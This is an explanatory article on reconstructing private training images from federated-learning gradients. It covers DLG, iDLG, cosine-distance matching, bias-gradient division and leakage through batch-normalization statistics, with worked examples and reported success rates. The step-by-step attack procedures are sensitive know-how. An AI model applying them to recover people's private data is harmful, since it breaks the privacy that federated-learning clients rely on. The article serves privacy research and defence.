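# Reconstructing training images from federated-learning gradients, and how far Laplacian noise prevents it

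## What federated learning shares and who can see it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, without any of them handing the data over. Each party, or client, such as a phone or a hospital, trains the model on its own data and sends a central server a long list of numbers describing how the model should change. The server combines these lists to improve the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the method and its name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

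In federated learning, each client keeps its training images and sends numbers calculated from them, such as gradients. Since 2019, researchers have shown that someone who obtains these numbers can often reconstruct the images, sometimes almost pixel for pixel. As one defence, the client can add random noise from the Laplace distribution before sending the numbers. How well this works depends a good deal on what the client sends and who receives it.

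### Phones and hospitals

McMahan and colleagues had phones in mind, because a phone holds its owner's photos and everything the owner types, data that is useful for training but unsuitable for copying to a data centre. Google later used federated learning to train models for its Android keyboard, Gboard. In *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report that one such run, for a Japanese language model, took 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Phones could take part only while plugged in, on Wi-Fi and sufficiently charged, and 8.5 million contributed in total.

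Privacy laws such as the GDPR in Europe and HIPAA in the United States often make it hard for hospitals to pool patient records. In *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology*, Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues (2026) trained a model to outline tumour tissue in microscope slides, using computers at university hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig and a server in Darmstadt. They used public slide collections instead of the hospitals' own patient data, so the study tested the network and the software. On one collection, the shared model scored 0.754 for overlap with the correct outlines (1 is perfect), against 0.719 for a model trained on the pooled data. The gap means little with only twelve training cases, but the result suggests that federation did not reduce accuracy.

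Larger projects include a 2022 study that trained a brain-tumour model across 71 institutions, according to the review *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists*. In the United States, the Cancer AI Alliance, which links four cancer centres, is trying out eight projects on de-identified clinical data, according to Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four. ICT&health's *European hospitals test federated cardiology data platform* describes a heart-disease project that moved on to real clinical data at seven hospitals in September 2026.

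### Gradients and batches

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss measures how wrong the network's answer is on a given example. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry tells how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the step.

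A small example shows how a gradient relates to an image. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0.5, and an image has two pixels, 0.2 and 0.8. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight and adds the results, which gives 0.5. If the correct answer is 1, the error is −0.5. When the loss is half the squared error, the gradient entry for each weight is the error times that weight's pixel, so the entries are −0.1 and −0.4. The gradient is therefore the image multiplied by −0.5.

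Clients usually average the gradient over a batch of images. A second image with pixels 0.6 and 0.4 and a right answer of 0 has a gradient of 0.3 and 0.2, which makes the average over the two images 0.1 and −0.1. Neither image is visible in that average, and two numbers cannot determine four unknown pixels.

Real networks have far more weights than an image has pixels. One of the networks that McMahan and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits has 1,663,370 weights, and each digit image has 784 pixels. The gradient has one entry per weight, so even when it is averaged over 100 such images, it has about 21 entries for every unknown pixel. Averaging over a batch therefore does not protect the images by itself, although recovering them is not guaranteed, because many entries may carry overlapping information.

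### One training round

Training runs in rounds, often hundreds or thousands of them. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the model's current weights.
2. Each of these clients runs the model on its own images and works out how the weights should change.
3. Each client sends its result to the server, along with the number of images it used.
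4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more images, and the outcome is the model for the next round.

What a client sends in the third step depends on the variant. In federated SGD, or FedSGD (the letters stand for stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method), each client computes one gradient over its local data and sends that. Write w for the current weights, η for the learning rate, gₖ for the gradient from client k, nₖ for its number of images and n for the total across clients. The server's update is then

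w′ = w − η × (sum over all clients of (nₖ / n) × gₖ).

A hospital with 600 images counts three times as much as one with 200.

FedSGD needs many rounds, and each round means sending the whole model down and an equally long list of numbers up. On a phone, this communication is the bottleneck. McMahan and colleagues assumed upload speeds of 1 megabyte per second or less and treated computation on the phone as negligible by comparison, so they let each client do more work between uploads. In federated averaging, or FedAvg, the client divides its images into batches of size B, takes one gradient step per batch, and goes through its whole dataset E times before sending its new weights to the server. A client with 600 images, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps between uploads. The server averages the returned weights in the same proportions as before. This cut the number of rounds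 by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments. FedSGD is the special case with a single pass and a single batch containing all the client's images.

The American cancer centres and the German hospitals both send weights.

### From weights back to a gradient

Sending weights instead of a gradient hides very little, because anyone who knows the weights before and after can subtract. If the client took one step, then w′ = w − ηg, and so

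g = (w − w′) / η.

In the toy model with a learning rate of 0.1, one step on the batch of two images moves the weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.49 and 0.51. The differences are 0.01 and −0.01. Dividing by 0.1 gives 0.1 and −0.1, exactly the averaged gradient. (Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy*, print this formula with the subtraction the other way round, which flips the sign of every entry. Their own update rule requires old minus new.)

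With several local steps, the recovered gradient is only approximate. Suppose the client in the toy example trains on its two images one at a time. After the first image the weights are 0.51 and 0.54, which slightly changes the second image's gradient. The client ends up at about 0.479 and 0.519. Subtracting these from the starting weights, then dividing by the learning rate and the two steps, gives 0.107 and −0.096, while the true gradient at the starting weights was 0.1 and −0.1. The error tends to grow with the learning rate and the number of steps.

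*Inverting Gradients* (Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues, 2020) treats the difference in weights as a sum of gradients and has the attacker imitate the client's local steps. The paper assumes that the server knows how many steps the client took, but points out that an attacker could otherwise try the possibilities, since the number is a small integer. The learning rate is even less likely to be secret, because basic FedAvg uses the same one for every client. An attacker who didn't know it could still estimate the summed gradients correctly up to a single scale factor.

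### Who can see an update

An eavesdropper intercepts traffic between a client and the server. To make use of an update, the eavesdropper also needs the model's architecture, its loss function and the weights that the client started from. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues assume the attacker has all of these, which is fairly realistic because the server sends the starting weights over the same connection and every participating client holds a copy. Ordinary encryption of the connection stops an eavesdropper on the network from reading updates, but the server can still read them because it has to decrypt what arrives. Some systems have no server, and clients pass gradients directly to their neighbours. Zhu, Liu and Han (2019) observed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* that any participant in such a system can attack the others.

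A curious server, often called "honest-but-curious" in the literature, follows the protocol while its operator tries to learn about the clients' data from what it receives. The operator doesn't need to intercept anything, because the server chose the architecture and the loss, sent out the weights, and receives each client's update together with its image count. Geiping and colleagues allow the operator to store and analyse each client's update separately, but not to change the model or send out false weights. Most attack research assumes this observer, and according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), so do most deployed systems. In the German pathology project, the observer would be whoever runs the server in Darmstadt, unless further protection hides the individual hospitals' uploads.

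The operator of a malicious server also tampers with the model before sending it out, so that the clients' updates reveal more. The operator can choose any starting weights, and *Learning to Invert* (2022) notes that well-chosen ones can expose a training image exactly even when the batch is large. Researchers who exclude malicious servers usually argue that clients could detect the tampering. *TIGER* (2026), a paper on recovering text from gradients, makes this argument only for clients that can audit the model. A hospital with technical staff might manage that, but a phone owner almost certainly won't. Daly and colleagues concede that under Google's older system, owners could inspect the software on their phones with substantial effort, but had no way to verify what the server was running.

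Secure aggregation, a widely used countermeasure, is a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a version in which every pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and share the mask 40, the server receives 43 and −35, which add up to the correct total of 8. The real protocol also wraps the numbers around at a fixed limit, so that a masked value looks uniformly random. Further steps keep the sum correct when up to a third of the clients drop out midway, and for about a thousand clients the protocol less than doubles the amount of data each one sends. The effect on an attacker is much like that of a bigger batch, because the server sees only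 one gradient combined from all the clients' images. The paper covers a server that follows the rules or lies about which clients have dropped out, but leaves an arbitrarily malicious server for later work.

Google has since stopped collecting gradients for some of its keyboard models. In the system that Daly and colleagues describe, already in production, the phone uploads its training data in encrypted form. The gradients are computed only inside trusted execution environments, sealed-off areas of a server's processor that the server's operator cannot look into. Only programs listed in a public log can obtain the decryption keys, and the phone checks the log before it uploads. The operator sees the results that those programs release, and outside auditors can check that the programs add enough noise first. An eavesdropper or a curious server therefore has no individual gradient to attack.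 However, the system relies heavily on the security of the hardware, which has known weaknesses, and the largest model trained this way so far has 10 million parameters.

### Why gradients seemed safe

The original case for the privacy of federated learning was sensible. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the data behind it and generally contains much less, that it serves only to improve one model, and that the server has no reason to keep it after use. Adding up many updates was expected to obscure whatever information remained. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2019 that "for a long time, people believed that gradients are safe to share", and Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen still described the belief as widespread in *iDLG* (2020).

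None of these arguments rules out a leak. An update can't hold more information than the images, but it could still hold nearly all of that information. Deleting updates after use is up to the server's operator, who is also the party that might want to inspect them. McMahan and colleagues themselves noted in a footnote that, for a simple text model, the non-zero gradient entries reveal exactly which words a person has typed. They added that a dense image network is a harder target, "though attacks are still possible". Bonawitz and colleagues raised the same concern about typed words that year as a reason for secure aggregation.

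Zhu and colleagues changed opinion about images by reconstructing them from shared gradients. They started from random pixels and adjusted them until the resulting gradient matched the one a client had shared. The recovered images differed from the originals by a mean squared error (the average squared difference per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1) of less than 0.03. The researchers used untrained networks that they had altered to make the method work, so it was unclear how far the result would carry over to realistic training.

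## How an image is recovered from a gradient

An attacker can recover an image from a gradient in two ways. If the network's first layer is fully connected, meaning that every unit takes in every pixel, the attacker can calculate the image exactly with one division per pixel. Otherwise the attacker has to search for the image, as Zhu and colleagues did, by adjusting a guess until its gradient matches the one the client sent. Most attacks on images use the search because image classifiers rarely begin with a fully connected layer. The division still matters in these attacks because many classifiers end with a fully connected layer.

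### Dividing by the bias gradient

A neural network consists of layers of small units, or neurons. A neuron in a fully connected layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products, and then adds one more adjustable number, the bias. With three inputs it computes

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b.

An activation function then transforms z before it goes to the next layer. The most common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

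Let δ, the neuron's error signal, be the rate at which the loss rises when z rises. It depends on the label and on everything later in the network, so an attacker doesn't know it in advance. Raising w₁ by a tiny amount raises z by x₁ times that amount, so the gradient entry for w₁ is δx₁. Raising b by a tiny amount raises z by exactly that amount, so the gradient entry for b is δ alone. The client sends both entries, and dividing one by the other gives

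xᵢ = (gradient for wᵢ) / (gradient for b) = δxᵢ / δ.

For an input of (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) and an error signal of 0.05, the weight gradient is (0.01, 0.04, 0.025) and the bias gradient is 0.05. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives back the input, (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The error signal cancels, so the attacker doesn't need the label or the model's weights for this step, and it works however many layers follow.

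The two-pixel model in the previous section had no bias. Its gradient was the image multiplied by −0.5, so an attacker who didn't know that factor would learn the image's pattern but not its brightness. With a bias, the gradient would also have included the −0.5 itself.

The attacker needs only one neuron whose error signal is not zero. Each neuron in the layer has its own error signal, but for a single image, every neuron with a nonzero error signal gives the same result. The error signal is zero when, for instance, z is negative and the ReLU outputs zero, so the neuron has no effect on the loss. The attacker would then be dividing zero by zero.

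The idea that gradients leak data is older than the attacks that made it famous. In *Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning via Additively Homomorphic Encryption*, Phong, Aono and colleagues (2017) pointed out that a curious server could learn about clients' data from what they sent, and proposed that clients encrypt their gradients so that the server could add them without decrypting them. Geiping and colleagues credit the same group with the first proofs that an attacker can recover the input of a single neuron or a single linear layer.

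They also extended the result to deeper networks. If a network consists only of fully connected layers and at least one of them has biases, its input follows uniquely from the gradient. The argument works backwards from the layer that has biases:

1. The bias gradients of that layer are its error signals, and the division gives the layer's input.
2. The attacker knows the layer's weights, and multiplying the error signals by them gives the rate at which the loss changes with each of the layer's inputs.
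3. Those inputs are the outputs of the layer before, so the attacker now has the error signals of that layer as well, and can divide its weight gradient by them even if it has no biases.
4. Repeating this leads back to the image.

The proof requires every layer to have at least one non-zero error signal. This condition is mild in practice, since a layer without one would contribute nothing to training on that image.

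### Two images in one gradient

When the client uses a batch, it averages the gradients of several images, so the division returns a mixture of those images. Suppose the second image is (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and its error signal at the same neuron is 0.15. Its weight gradient is then (0.09, 0.06, 0.015). Averaging this with the first image's gradient gives (0.05, 0.05, 0.02), and the average bias gradient is 0.10. The division returns (0.5, 0.5, 0.2), which is a quarter of the first image plus three quarters of the second. Each image's share is its error signal divided by the sum of the error signals.

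Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, note that the shares always add up to one but can be negative, because two images can push the same neuron in opposite directions. If the second image's error signal is −0.03 instead, the shares are 2.5 and −1.5 and the division returns (−0.4, 1.4, 1.1). The first value is darker than black and the other two are brighter than white, so an attacker would at least recognise the result as a mixture.

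Different neurons mix the images in different proportions, which gives the attacker more information. If each image in the example is treated as a point with three coordinates, both mixtures lie on the straight line through the two original images. Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, prove more generally that with B images in the batch, every ratio of weight to bias gradient lies in the flat space that passes through all B images, which has at most B − 1 dimensions. An attacker with enough neurons can therefore find this space, but not where the images are in it. Without noise, the attacker can usually also find the number of images by counting the independent directions in the weight gradient.

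If a neuron's ReLU is active for only one image in a batch, only that image has a non-zero error signal, and dividing the neuron's weight gradient by its bias gradient returns the image exactly. Averaging over the batch doesn't change the result, because it shrinks both gradients by the same factor. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi use this to recover the images in a batch step by step. They run each candidate image through their own copy of the model and check whether any label would produce the bias gradients that the client sent, which separates real images from mixtures. Then they calculate the real images' share of the gradient and subtract it. Some neurons that mixed two images now have only one left, so the division works there too, and the process can continue until no images remain.

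### Why convolutional layers need a different method

Image networks usually begin with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, say 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values they cover and adds up the results. A 32 by 32 pixel image has about a thousand positions, and each grid uses the same few weights at all of them.

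The gradient for one of these convolutional weights is a sum over all the positions in the image. Dividing it by the bias gradient gives a mixture of about a thousand small patches of the image, just as the gradient of a batch gives a mixture of images.

An attacker can compute the exact input to the network's final fully connected layer from that layer's gradient, at least for a single image. This input is a list of features that the convolutional layers computed from the image. How much detail the features retain depends on the network. If the convolutional layers keep their outputs at nearly the full size of the image, the features can amount to a distorted copy of it. A network that condenses the image into a few hundred numbers discards most of the detail.

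### Gradient matching

Zhu and colleagues avoided the problem by not solving for the image directly. Their method, Deep Leakage from Gradients or DLG, relies on the fact that calculating a gradient from an image is easy even when the reverse is hard. The attacker needs the model, its current weights and the client's gradient, and proceeds as follows:

1. Fill a dummy image and a dummy label with random numbers from a normal distribution.
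2. Run the dummy image through the model and compute the gradient that a client would have sent for it.
3. Subtract the client's real gradient from this dummy gradient, entry by entry, then square the differences and add them up.
4. Work out how this sum would change with each dummy pixel and each entry of the dummy label, and move all of them in the direction that lowers it.
5. Go back to step 2 and repeat.

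In symbols, if ∇W is the real gradient and ∇W′ the dummy gradient, the attacker minimises

D = ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖²

over the dummy image x′ and the dummy label y′, for example with the update x′ ← x′ − η × ∂D/∂x′ and the same for y′, where η is a step size. Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. DLG keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image.

In the two-pixel model from the previous section, both weights are 0.5, the correct answer is 1, and the private image (0.2, 0.8) has the gradient (−0.1, −0.4). Suppose the attacker knows the correct answer and starts from the dummy image (0.6, 0.6). The model's output for it is 0.6, so the error is −0.4 and the dummy gradient is (−0.24, −0.24). The squared distance to the real gradient is 0.14² + 0.16², or about 0.045. With a step size of 1, the first update moves the dummy image to (0.48, 0.72) and lowers the squared distance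 to 0.021. After five updates, the dummy image is (0.22, 0.82) and the squared distance is below 0.0001.

A real attack differs from this mainly in size. The dummy image has thousands of pixels, and the gradient may have millions of entries. The distance can have many low points that are not the private image, so the starting point matters and attackers often run the search several times.

A class such as "cat" cannot change gradually, so Zhu and colleagues gave the dummy label one number per class and passed these through softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The search can then shift probability smoothly from one class to another.

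Step 4 takes the derivative of something that already contains a derivative, so the network must be twice differentiable. This is a problem with the ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero and is constant everywhere else. Zhu and colleagues replaced the ReLU with the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function whose values lie between 0 and 1. They also removed the strides, the settings that make a convolutional layer skip positions and so shrink its output. They gave differentiability as the reason for both changes, but strides don't affect differentiability. Removing them probably helped because the later layers then keep more of the image's detail.

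They made the updates with L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates the curvature of the objective from its recent steps and can therefore choose a better direction than plain gradient descent. They ran it for 1,200 iterations per image. Zhu and colleagues published a version of the search that has fewer than 20 lines of code and runs for 300 iterations.

The search was at first too slow when the gradient came from a batch of images. The average gradient is the same whatever order the images are in, so a batch of eight has 40,320 equally good solutions, one for each order. The researchers suspected that the optimizer was being pulled towards several of them at once. The search converged when they updated only one dummy image at each step, in rotation, though larger batches needed more steps.

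### What DLG recovered

Zhu and colleagues tested DLG on four public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 (small colour photos of 100 kinds of object), SVHN (house numbers) and LFW (faces). The digits were the easiest to recover, since they are grey on a plain background, and the faces took the most iterations. The mean squared error stayed below 0.03 on all four. They describe the recovered images as almost identical to the originals apart from a few stray pixels.

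"Deep Leakage from Gradients" compares DLG with an earlier method by Melis and colleagues, which trains a generative adversarial network (GAN), a network that learns to produce images like those it was trained on. The earlier method's error was above 0.2 on every collection of images. Even a plain mid-grey square would have an error of only about 0.08 against an image whose pixels are spread evenly between black and white. The earlier method also needed to know the class of the image, and it produced a typical member of that class. For a house number, it drew a recognisable 9 that wasn't the 9 in the private photo. DLG recovered the photo itself without example images or a label.

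Zhu and colleagues wrote that the attack could happen at any time during training, because nothing in the method depends on how far training has got, but they tested it only on untrained networks. The paper names ResNet-56, a fairly deep network, but according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the published code attacks a small convolutional network of the LeNet type, with sigmoids. Geiping and colleagues found no tangible results for deeper networks in the DLG paper, and noted that the small network has a large fully connected layer. The division described above recovers such a layer's whole input from its gradient, which must make the search much easier.

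### Reading the label from signs

DLG searches for the image and the label together, and a change in one can offset the effect of a change in the other on the gradient. In the two-pixel model, the darker image (0.1, 0.4) with label 1.25 has exactly the same gradient as the private image (0.2, 0.8) with label 1. An attacker who doesn't know the label can't tell which image is the private one. A classifier's label can take only certain values, but a wrong guess still tends to spoil the recovered image.

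Zhao and colleagues showed that for a single image there is no need to guess. Their method, iDLG, applies to classifiers that train with the cross-entropy loss, which is the standard choice. The last layer of such a network computes one score per class, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The error signal of each score then has a simple form:

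- for the correct class, its probability minus 1, which is always negative
- for every other class, its probability, which is always positive.

Suppose a network assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three classes, and the third class is correct. The error signals are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.7. Whatever the probabilities, only the correct class has a negative error signal, so the sign identifies the label.

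Clients send the gradients of the last layer's weights rather than these error signals. Each class's weight gradient is its error signal multiplied by the features that enter the layer. After a ReLU or a sigmoid the features are never negative, so the weight gradient keeps the sign of the error signal. With the features 0.4 and 1.0, the weight gradients are (0.08, 0.2) for the first class, (0.2, 0.5) for the second and (−0.28, −0.7) for the third. If the features can be negative, the attacker looks for the class whose weight gradient points the opposite way from all the others.

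The rule holds for any architecture and at any stage of training because it follows from the loss, not the weights. In tests on a small, randomly initialised network, with 1,000 runs on each dataset, iDLG found the right label every time. DLG found it in 89.9% of runs on MNIST, 83.3% on CIFAR-100 and 79.1% on LFW, whose labels are 5,749 different people. Once the label is known, the attacker keeps it fixed and searches only for the image, which also improved the reconstructions, most clearly for faces. In one example, iDLG needed 90 iterations to reach a quality that took DLG 200. In medical uses, the label itself can be sensitive, as it may be the diagnosis.

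Zhao and colleagues point out that iDLG works only if the attacker has a separate gradient for every image. In an average over a batch, the error signal for a class is the average probability the network gave that class minus the class's share of the batch. Suppose an untrained network gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. If one image in a batch of ten shows a cat, the signal for "cat" is about 0.1 − 0.1 = 0, so its sign doesn't reveal whether the batch contains a cat. If two of the ten show cats, the signal is about −0.1. The signal still depends on the number of cats, but the attacker has to estimate the average probabilities to work out that number.

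In *See Through Gradients*, Yin (2021) recovered the labels of a whole batch from the gradient of the final layer. According to Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, such batch methods identify which labels occur but not which image each belongs to. Their attack assigns a label to every image it recovers by trying all the classes and keeping the one that fits the bias gradients. In their review of the field, *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that most attackers who search for images now determine the labels first.

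### Comparing directions instead of distances

Geiping and colleagues kept the search but changed the way it compares gradients and the way it moves. A gradient has a length and a direction. Its length, they argued, mostly reflects how well the model already handles the image, and in a trained model it is often tiny. The direction carries more information about what the image contains. They therefore replaced the squared distance with the cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between the two gradients, and added a smoothness penalty. Their attack minimises

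1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖) + α × TV(x′),

where g is the client's gradient, g′ is the dummy gradient and x′ is the dummy image, whose pixels must stay between 0 and 1. The fraction is the cosine of the angle. It equals 1 when the gradients point the same way, whatever their lengths, and then the first part of the expression is zero.

Because the cosine distance ignores the gradient's length, it can fail to determine an image's brightness in very simple models. In the two-pixel model, every darker copy of the private image has a gradient in the same direction, so the cosine distance is the same for all of them. In a network with several layers and biases, brightness generally affects the direction too, and the problem mostly disappears.

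TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences in brightness between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 has a total variation of 0.6, while the same values in the order 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 give 1.8. Photos are mostly smooth with a few edges, so their total variation is low, while speckled images have a high one. The number α sets how strongly the search avoids speckle.

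The third change was to replace the L-BFGS optimizer with Adam, which keeps running averages of past derivatives. L-BFGS estimates curvature, and because the objective already contains a gradient, this amounts to estimating third derivatives, which behave badly in networks with ReLUs. Geiping and colleagues gave Adam only the sign of each pixel's derivative, a technique from work on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. They treated the label as known, relying on iDLG.

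The comparison of the old and new methods used the first 100 images of the CIFAR-10 validation set, attacked one at a time. The measure of quality was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer reconstruction, and a mean squared error of 0.03 corresponds to about 15 decibels.

| Network | Squared distance with L-BFGS | Cosine distance, total variation and Adam |
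|---|---|---|
| DLG's small sigmoid network, untrained | 46.25 | 18.00 |
| DLG's small sigmoid network, trained | 13.24 | 18.08 |
| ResNet, untrained | 10.29 | 19.83 |
| ResNet, trained | 6.90 | 13.95 |

The old recipe is far better on the network Zhu and colleagues designed it for. Its 46 decibels there correspond to an error of about 0.00002, which is too small to see. It fails on a trained ResNet, where its error is about 0.2. The new recipe never comes close to a perfect copy, but its images are recognisable on all four networks. The researchers ran it only once per image, whereas they ran the old one 8 or 16 times from different starting points.

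The comparison slightly favors the new method because Geiping and colleagues adjusted the weight of the smoothness penalty for each network, and used no penalty for the untrained ResNet. A real attacker doesn't have the original images and would have to judge by eye which weight works best.

They also tested how much each change contributed, using a trained ResNet-18 and ten images. The full method averaged 20.12 decibels. Going back to the squared distance lowered this to 15.13, and going back to L-BFGS lowered it to 5.13. Leaving out the smoothness penalty gave 19.96, a difference well within the margin of error. In this test, nearly all of the improvement came from the optimizer and the cosine distance.

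### Newer versions

Gradient matching is still the core of most image reconstruction attacks, and according to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the objective has hardly changed since 2019. Researchers mainly vary the distance measure and the extra knowledge used to narrow the search. For example, Yin's method, as described in the review by Guo and colleagues, returns to the squared distance but adds four penalties, one using statistics that some networks store about their training data.

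Bouros and Liavas combine the division with the search. They use the ratios of weight to bias gradients to find the flat space that contains the images of a batch, and then search only within it. For eight colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and a fully connected first layer, this reduces the unknowns from 24,576 pixel values to 56 coefficients. In a milder version, the search can leave the space but is penalised for doing so. The rest of the objective is the cosine distance and total variation of Geiping and colleagues.

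*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) describes attacks that use a pretrained generator, in which the attacker adjusts the short code from which the generator produces an image instead of adjusting the pixels. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) credits GANs and diffusion models with further gains in quality. Guo and colleagues rate searching over pixels directly as more practical because it needs no generator, though its results are often poor. They also found that searching over a generator's code recovers only an image with similar content, not the original.

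## When reconstruction works on gradients without noise

Noise can only prevent leakage that would otherwise happen, and how much gradients leak without it varies widely. Zhu and colleagues reconstructed single images almost exactly from the gradients of a small untrained network, while other researchers have recovered nothing recognisable from standard networks under ordinary training. The outcome depends on how many images the client averages over, how large they are, which network it trains and for how long, and what the attacker knows besides the gradient.

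### Batch size and image size

Each image in a batch adds unknown pixels, but the gradient stays the same length. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used this in *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* to show that if the network has fewer weights than the batch has pixel values, then under some smoothness conditions other batches produce exactly the same update as the real one. The digit network of McMahan and colleagues has 1.7 million weights, so it would reach that point at a batch of 2,122 images. The other batches can be so close to the real one that nobody could see the difference, so the theorem offers less protection than it seems to. It also doesn't guarantee that an attacker will succeed with smaller batches.

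In practice, attacks that search for the images get worse long before that. Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, ran the attack of Geiping and colleagues on 50 small CIFAR-10 photos with a ResNet-18. Each batch took about 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. They scored the results with LPIPS, a perceptual distance that is 0 for identical images. The average score was 0.19 for the gradient of a single image and 0.45 for a gradient averaged over 16 images.

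They concluded that a batch size smaller than 32 is not safe, but their figures show no more protection at 32 than at 16. At both sizes, the average distance was 0.45 and the best reconstruction scored 0.18. The best reconstruction from a batch of 32 was about as close to its original as a typical reconstruction from a batch of one.

Zhang and colleagues tested batch sizes from 8 to 128 on five image datasets, adding a tiny random perturbation to every gradient. Larger batches mostly gave worse reconstructions. But the PSNR was always between 6.7 and 10.5 decibels, and a plain grey square would score about 11 against an image with evenly spread brightness. The attack had already largely failed at a batch size of 8, so these experiments are weak evidence of how much larger batches protect the images.

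Larger images are also harder to recover. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, while one of 224 by 224, a common size for photos from the ImageNet collection, has 150,528. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports recovering the rough structure and colours of one ImageNet photo from the gradients of Swin-T, a transformer classifier. With two photos in the batch, the result was little more than noise, and the SSIM, which is 1 for identical images, fell from 0.39 to 0.11.

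### What the attacker knows about normalization and labels

Many image networks contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the values passing through them to a standard mean and spread. During training, these layers use the mean and variance of the current batch. They also keep running averages of both over all batches, which they use in evaluation mode. An attacker who knows the private batch's mean and variance can rescale the dummy images in the same way, but otherwise has to estimate them during the search.

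Huang and colleagues found that the published code of Geiping and colleagues gives the attacker these private statistics. They tried two ways of doing without them:

- Substituting the running averages gave poor reconstructions.
- Estimating the statistics from the dummy images, with a penalty for straying from the running averages, worked better. A batch of 16 small photos lost some detail, but a single ImageNet photo was no longer recognisable.

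For batches of 32 small photos, the average LPIPS rose only from 0.45 to 0.48 when the attacker had to estimate the statistics. The best reconstruction worsened more, from 0.18 to 0.29.

Wang, Hugh and Li, in *More Than Enough Is Too Much* (2024), traced the problem to the published code, which put the client's network in evaluation mode. In that mode the layers use fixed averages that the attacker also has, whereas a real client uses training mode. When they corrected this, the attack recovered almost nothing from untrained ResNets.

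Clients can still give the statistics away. Many systems send the running averages along with the weights, and in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* the researchers showed how a curious server can use them. With the default settings, each new running average is nine tenths of the old one plus one tenth of the batch's value. The server sent out the old average and receives the new one, so

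batch mean = 10 × new average − 9 × old average.

If a batch-normalization layer's running mean gives each new batch a weight of 0.1 and moves from 0.50 to 0.53, the batch mean was (0.53 − 0.9 × 0.50) / 0.1 = 0.8. The batch variance can be calculated in much the same way. The calculation is exact only if the client takes a single training step. *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?* (2022) describes an attack that uses the shared statistics to recover images even after a full pass through the data, though only from clients that the paper classes as high-risk. Huang and colleagues recommend that clients use batch normalization but not share the statistics.

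Labels matter for a similar reason. The sign rule of Zhao and colleagues finds the label of a single image, but it can't tell how many images in a batch share a label. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so every batch of more than ten images repeats at least one. Wang and colleagues point out that real clients often hold only a few classes each, which makes repeats more common. Huang and colleagues got visibly worse reconstructions of a batch of 16 images when the attacker also had to find the labels.

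### Untrained and trained networks

The DLG code starts from unusually large weights. Wang and colleagues found that it draws them uniformly from −0.5 to 0.5, whereas PyTorch, which most researchers use, narrows the range as a layer gets more inputs. For a layer with 400 inputs, PyTorch's range is −0.05 to 0.05.

They ran DLG on single CIFAR-10 photos with both kinds of starting weights and with a pretrained network. The PyTorch weights gave noisy reconstructions, and the pretrained network gave images that were hardly recognisable. Even with the large weights, DLG succeeded only when the search happened to start from a good point. Wang and colleagues explain that gradients shrink towards zero as the loss falls, so the gradients of a well-trained network contain less information about each image. Geiping and colleagues had also recovered worse images from a trained ResNet than from an untrained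 one.

Batch normalization can reverse the pattern, so that a pretrained network leaks more than an untrained one. With ResNets in the correct training mode, Wang and colleagues recovered random noise from untrained networks but a few recognisable things from pretrained ones, such as a red round object. From a batch of eight, they could make out a four-legged animal and a cup or jar. They attribute this to the pretrained network's running averages resembling the statistics of a new batch, which makes the mode matter less. An early round is therefore not always the most dangerous, and many projects start from a pretrained network anyway.

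### Network architecture

Small design choices can determine whether an attack works. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* reports attacks on two versions of ResNet-18 with the same depth and size, one with normalization before each convolution and the other with normalization after. In training mode, the attacks recovered recognisable images only from the version with normalization first.

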